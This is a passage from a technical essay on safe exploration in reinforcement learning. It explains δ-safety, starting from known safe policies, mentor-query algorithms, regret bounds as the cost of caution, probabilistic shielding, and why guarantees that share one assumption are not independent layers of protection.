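Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the agent to policies that leave it able to return to its home state. A policy is safe at level δ if the agent, recalled at a random time, could get back with probability at least δ. For example, a helicopter that learns to fly at safety level 0.99 can land safely with 99% probability whenever its owner ends the experiment.

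They use small examples to show why simpler definitions fail:

- A list of safe states is not enough. If a weak bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing at each crossing, a car can cross it 22 times and still have an 80% chance of coming through, but a car that crosses it forever will certainly fall. Whether the bridge is safe depends on the policy.
- It is not enough that some way home exists. If the road back is either the left one or the right one, and the car can't tell which, it may know for certain that it could return and still take the wrong road.
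- The average model is not enough either, because a policy can look safe under the average of two possible worlds while being unsafe under the two taken separately.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the safety condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. The stricter condition can rule out some safe policies, but in simulations, including one of Mars terrain exploration, their method explored better than methods that ignored safety.

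The information about the trap comes from a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each possible version of the dynamics. The belief also has to link different places, so that the agent can learn something about one slope from what it sees on another. The level δ is an average over this belief. If the belief assigns almost zero probability to a bridge having collapsed, the method will send the car across even when it has.

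### Starting from something safe

A second reply is to start the agent in a safe place or with a safe policy. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm for a rover on an unknown map. The algorithm starts from a set of points that the engineer knows to be safe and expands it step by step, and the rover must also be able to get back. The method assumes that the map is finite and that moves are deterministic. Like other methods with Gaussian-process error bars, it depends on how well the kernel describes the unknown function.

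SOOPER instead starts from a safe prior policy. Other algorithms that satisfy initially unknown constraints during learning tend to need more than that. According to the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues, the two algorithms closest to their own also require regular resets and an agent that observes its safety costs.

Suppose a car reaches a fork, and its engineer has given it one road known to be safe. The car takes that road, and if driving it reveals nothing about the other road, the car never tries the other. If the other road is much faster, the car loses time on every trip. The regret theorems for methods that start from a known safe policy do not count this loss, because their comparison policies or their assumptions about the prior policy exclude the faster road.

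### Asking a mentor

A mentor can show the agent what to do without the agent having to try it. In the method of Plaut and colleagues (2025), the agent begins with no prior knowledge, works without resets and never uses its rewards to learn. At every step it does the following:

1. It works out which action an ordinary learning algorithm would choose.
2. It searches its record of earlier requests for help for the nearest state in which the mentor chose that same action.
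3. If that state is within a distance ε, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the answer.

It also asks at random now and then, to train the ordinary algorithm.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called local generalisation: reusing the mentor's action from one state in another state at distance D raises the chance of a catastrophe by at most LD, for some constant L. In a familiar state, D is at most ε, so each mistake the ordinary algorithm makes there adds at most Lε to the risk. With L = 1, ε = 0.001 and 32 mistakes, the total extra risk is at most about 0.032. A catastrophe could spoil up to a million steps, so the limit on regret is about 0.032 × 1,000,000 = 32,000.

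Both the extra risk and the rate of asking go to zero as runs get longer, but the rates depend strongly on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. For a million steps, with all constants and logarithms set to 1, the formulas give:

| Dimensions n | Requests for help | Extra risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks for help at more than half of all steps, and the theorem still allows a probability of catastrophe above 50%. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but they expect that an initial set of recorded data would considerably reduce the number of requests.

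The 2024 paper proves that, in general, any algorithm that asks the mentor for help at a rate that goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some problem, even if the mentor can always avoid one. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. It also assumes that the agent measures distances between states correctly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is a major open problem. In one of their examples, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that measured only size would treat two very different cases as the same.

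An engineer who wants to know the actual risk needs to know L, even though the agent doesn't. If L is 100 instead of 1, the limit on the extra risk for n = 1 rises from 0.03 to 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The mentor is also the comparison policy, so a mentor who crashes sets a low standard. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy (2019) in which the agent can outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires a finite number of states and possible worlds.

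### What caution costs

A regret bound is more useful for judging how much reward a safety method gives up. A car that never leaves its parking space meets almost any safety guarantee, but it earns nothing. If the best safe policy earns 10 per trip, the parked car has a regret of 10 million after a million trips. A proof of sublinear regret against the best safe policy rules out this behaviour, because the average loss per trip must shrink towards zero.

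The bound also puts an upper limit on how much reward the agent loses by being cautious. An engineer who doubles a safety margin can see how this limit changes, though the actual loss may be much smaller. Lower bounds show how much of the loss is unavoidable. Zuo and colleagues prove that any algorithm must lose some reward while finding out which actions are safe, even if every safe policy has a perfectly predictable return.

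Safety rules can also make learning easier. Suppose a car can take either a mountain pass, where the travel time varies a great deal, or a valley road, where it never changes. If a rule forbids the pass, the car no longer has to average over many trips to find out which road is faster. In the regret bound of Zuo and colleagues, the term for random variation depends only on what can happen under safe policies, so it disappears in this example. The regret from finding out that the pass is forbidden remains.

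Finally, comparing the terms of a bound can help an engineer decide which error to reduce first. In the simulation lemma with γ = 0.99, reducing the reward error by 0.001 lowers the bound on the error in the return by 0.1, while reducing the transition error by the same amount lowers it by about 5. The transition error is therefore the better place to start unless it is much harder to reduce. These are worst-case effects, so the order could be different in a test on the actual system.

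### Two theorems with one assumption

Neither low regret nor safety implies the other, so a complete guarantee needs a theorem for each. SOOPER has both, and its regret theorem includes the safety result and adds a bound on lost reward.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) likewise proves safety and performance separately. Its shield gives each state a risk allowance, the highest permitted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. When the agent acts, it divides its allowance among the possible next states. Suppose the allowance is 0.1 and two next states are equally likely. The agent may give them 0.1 each, or 0.2 to one and 0 to the other, as long as it can stay within those limits from there. One theorem shows that any policy that obeys these rules and depends only on the current state and allowance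 is safe both during and after training. Another result shows that the best policy under the shield earns nearly as much as the best safe policy, which does not follow from the safety theorem alone.

Both results require exact knowledge of the transition probabilities that matter for safety. If the state with the allowance of 0.2 is really reached 80% of the time, the risk can be 0.16 instead of 0.1.

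With a learned model, the safety and regret proofs both assume that the model's error bound holds. SOOPER's safety proof requires the true dynamics to lie within the error bars, because otherwise the predicted cost may be too low. The regret proof requires the same, because otherwise the predicted return may be too low and the agent may never try the best policy. The whole regret analysis in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explicitly assumes that the true transition probabilities lie in the set of plausible models in every episode.

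Guarantees from two theorems that share an assumption can fail together, so they are not independent layers of protection. If each failed independently with probability 1%, both would fail in 1 of 10,000 cases. When both depend on the same error bars, the chance that neither guarantee applies can be the full 1%. That 1% is justified only if the assumptions behind the error bars hold, including that the norm bound B is large enough.

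Regret can be low even when the error bars are wrong. Suppose a car's error bars put its braking rate between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s², but the true rate is 4 m/s². The car then brakes too late for a sign where the speed limit drops from 30 m/s to 20 m/s. As before, breaking the limit saves a little time, so the car's regret is negative. SOOPER keeps only dynamics that fit all its earlier error bars, so later measurements cannot bring the true braking rate back into the set. At most, they can show that no plausible model is left.

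A second safeguard gives independent protection only if it depends on a different assumption. For example, an engineer could cap the car's speed at 20 m/s on the whole road. The car would then pass the sign at a legal speed even if its brakes were weak, but it would lose time wherever the limit is 30 m/s.
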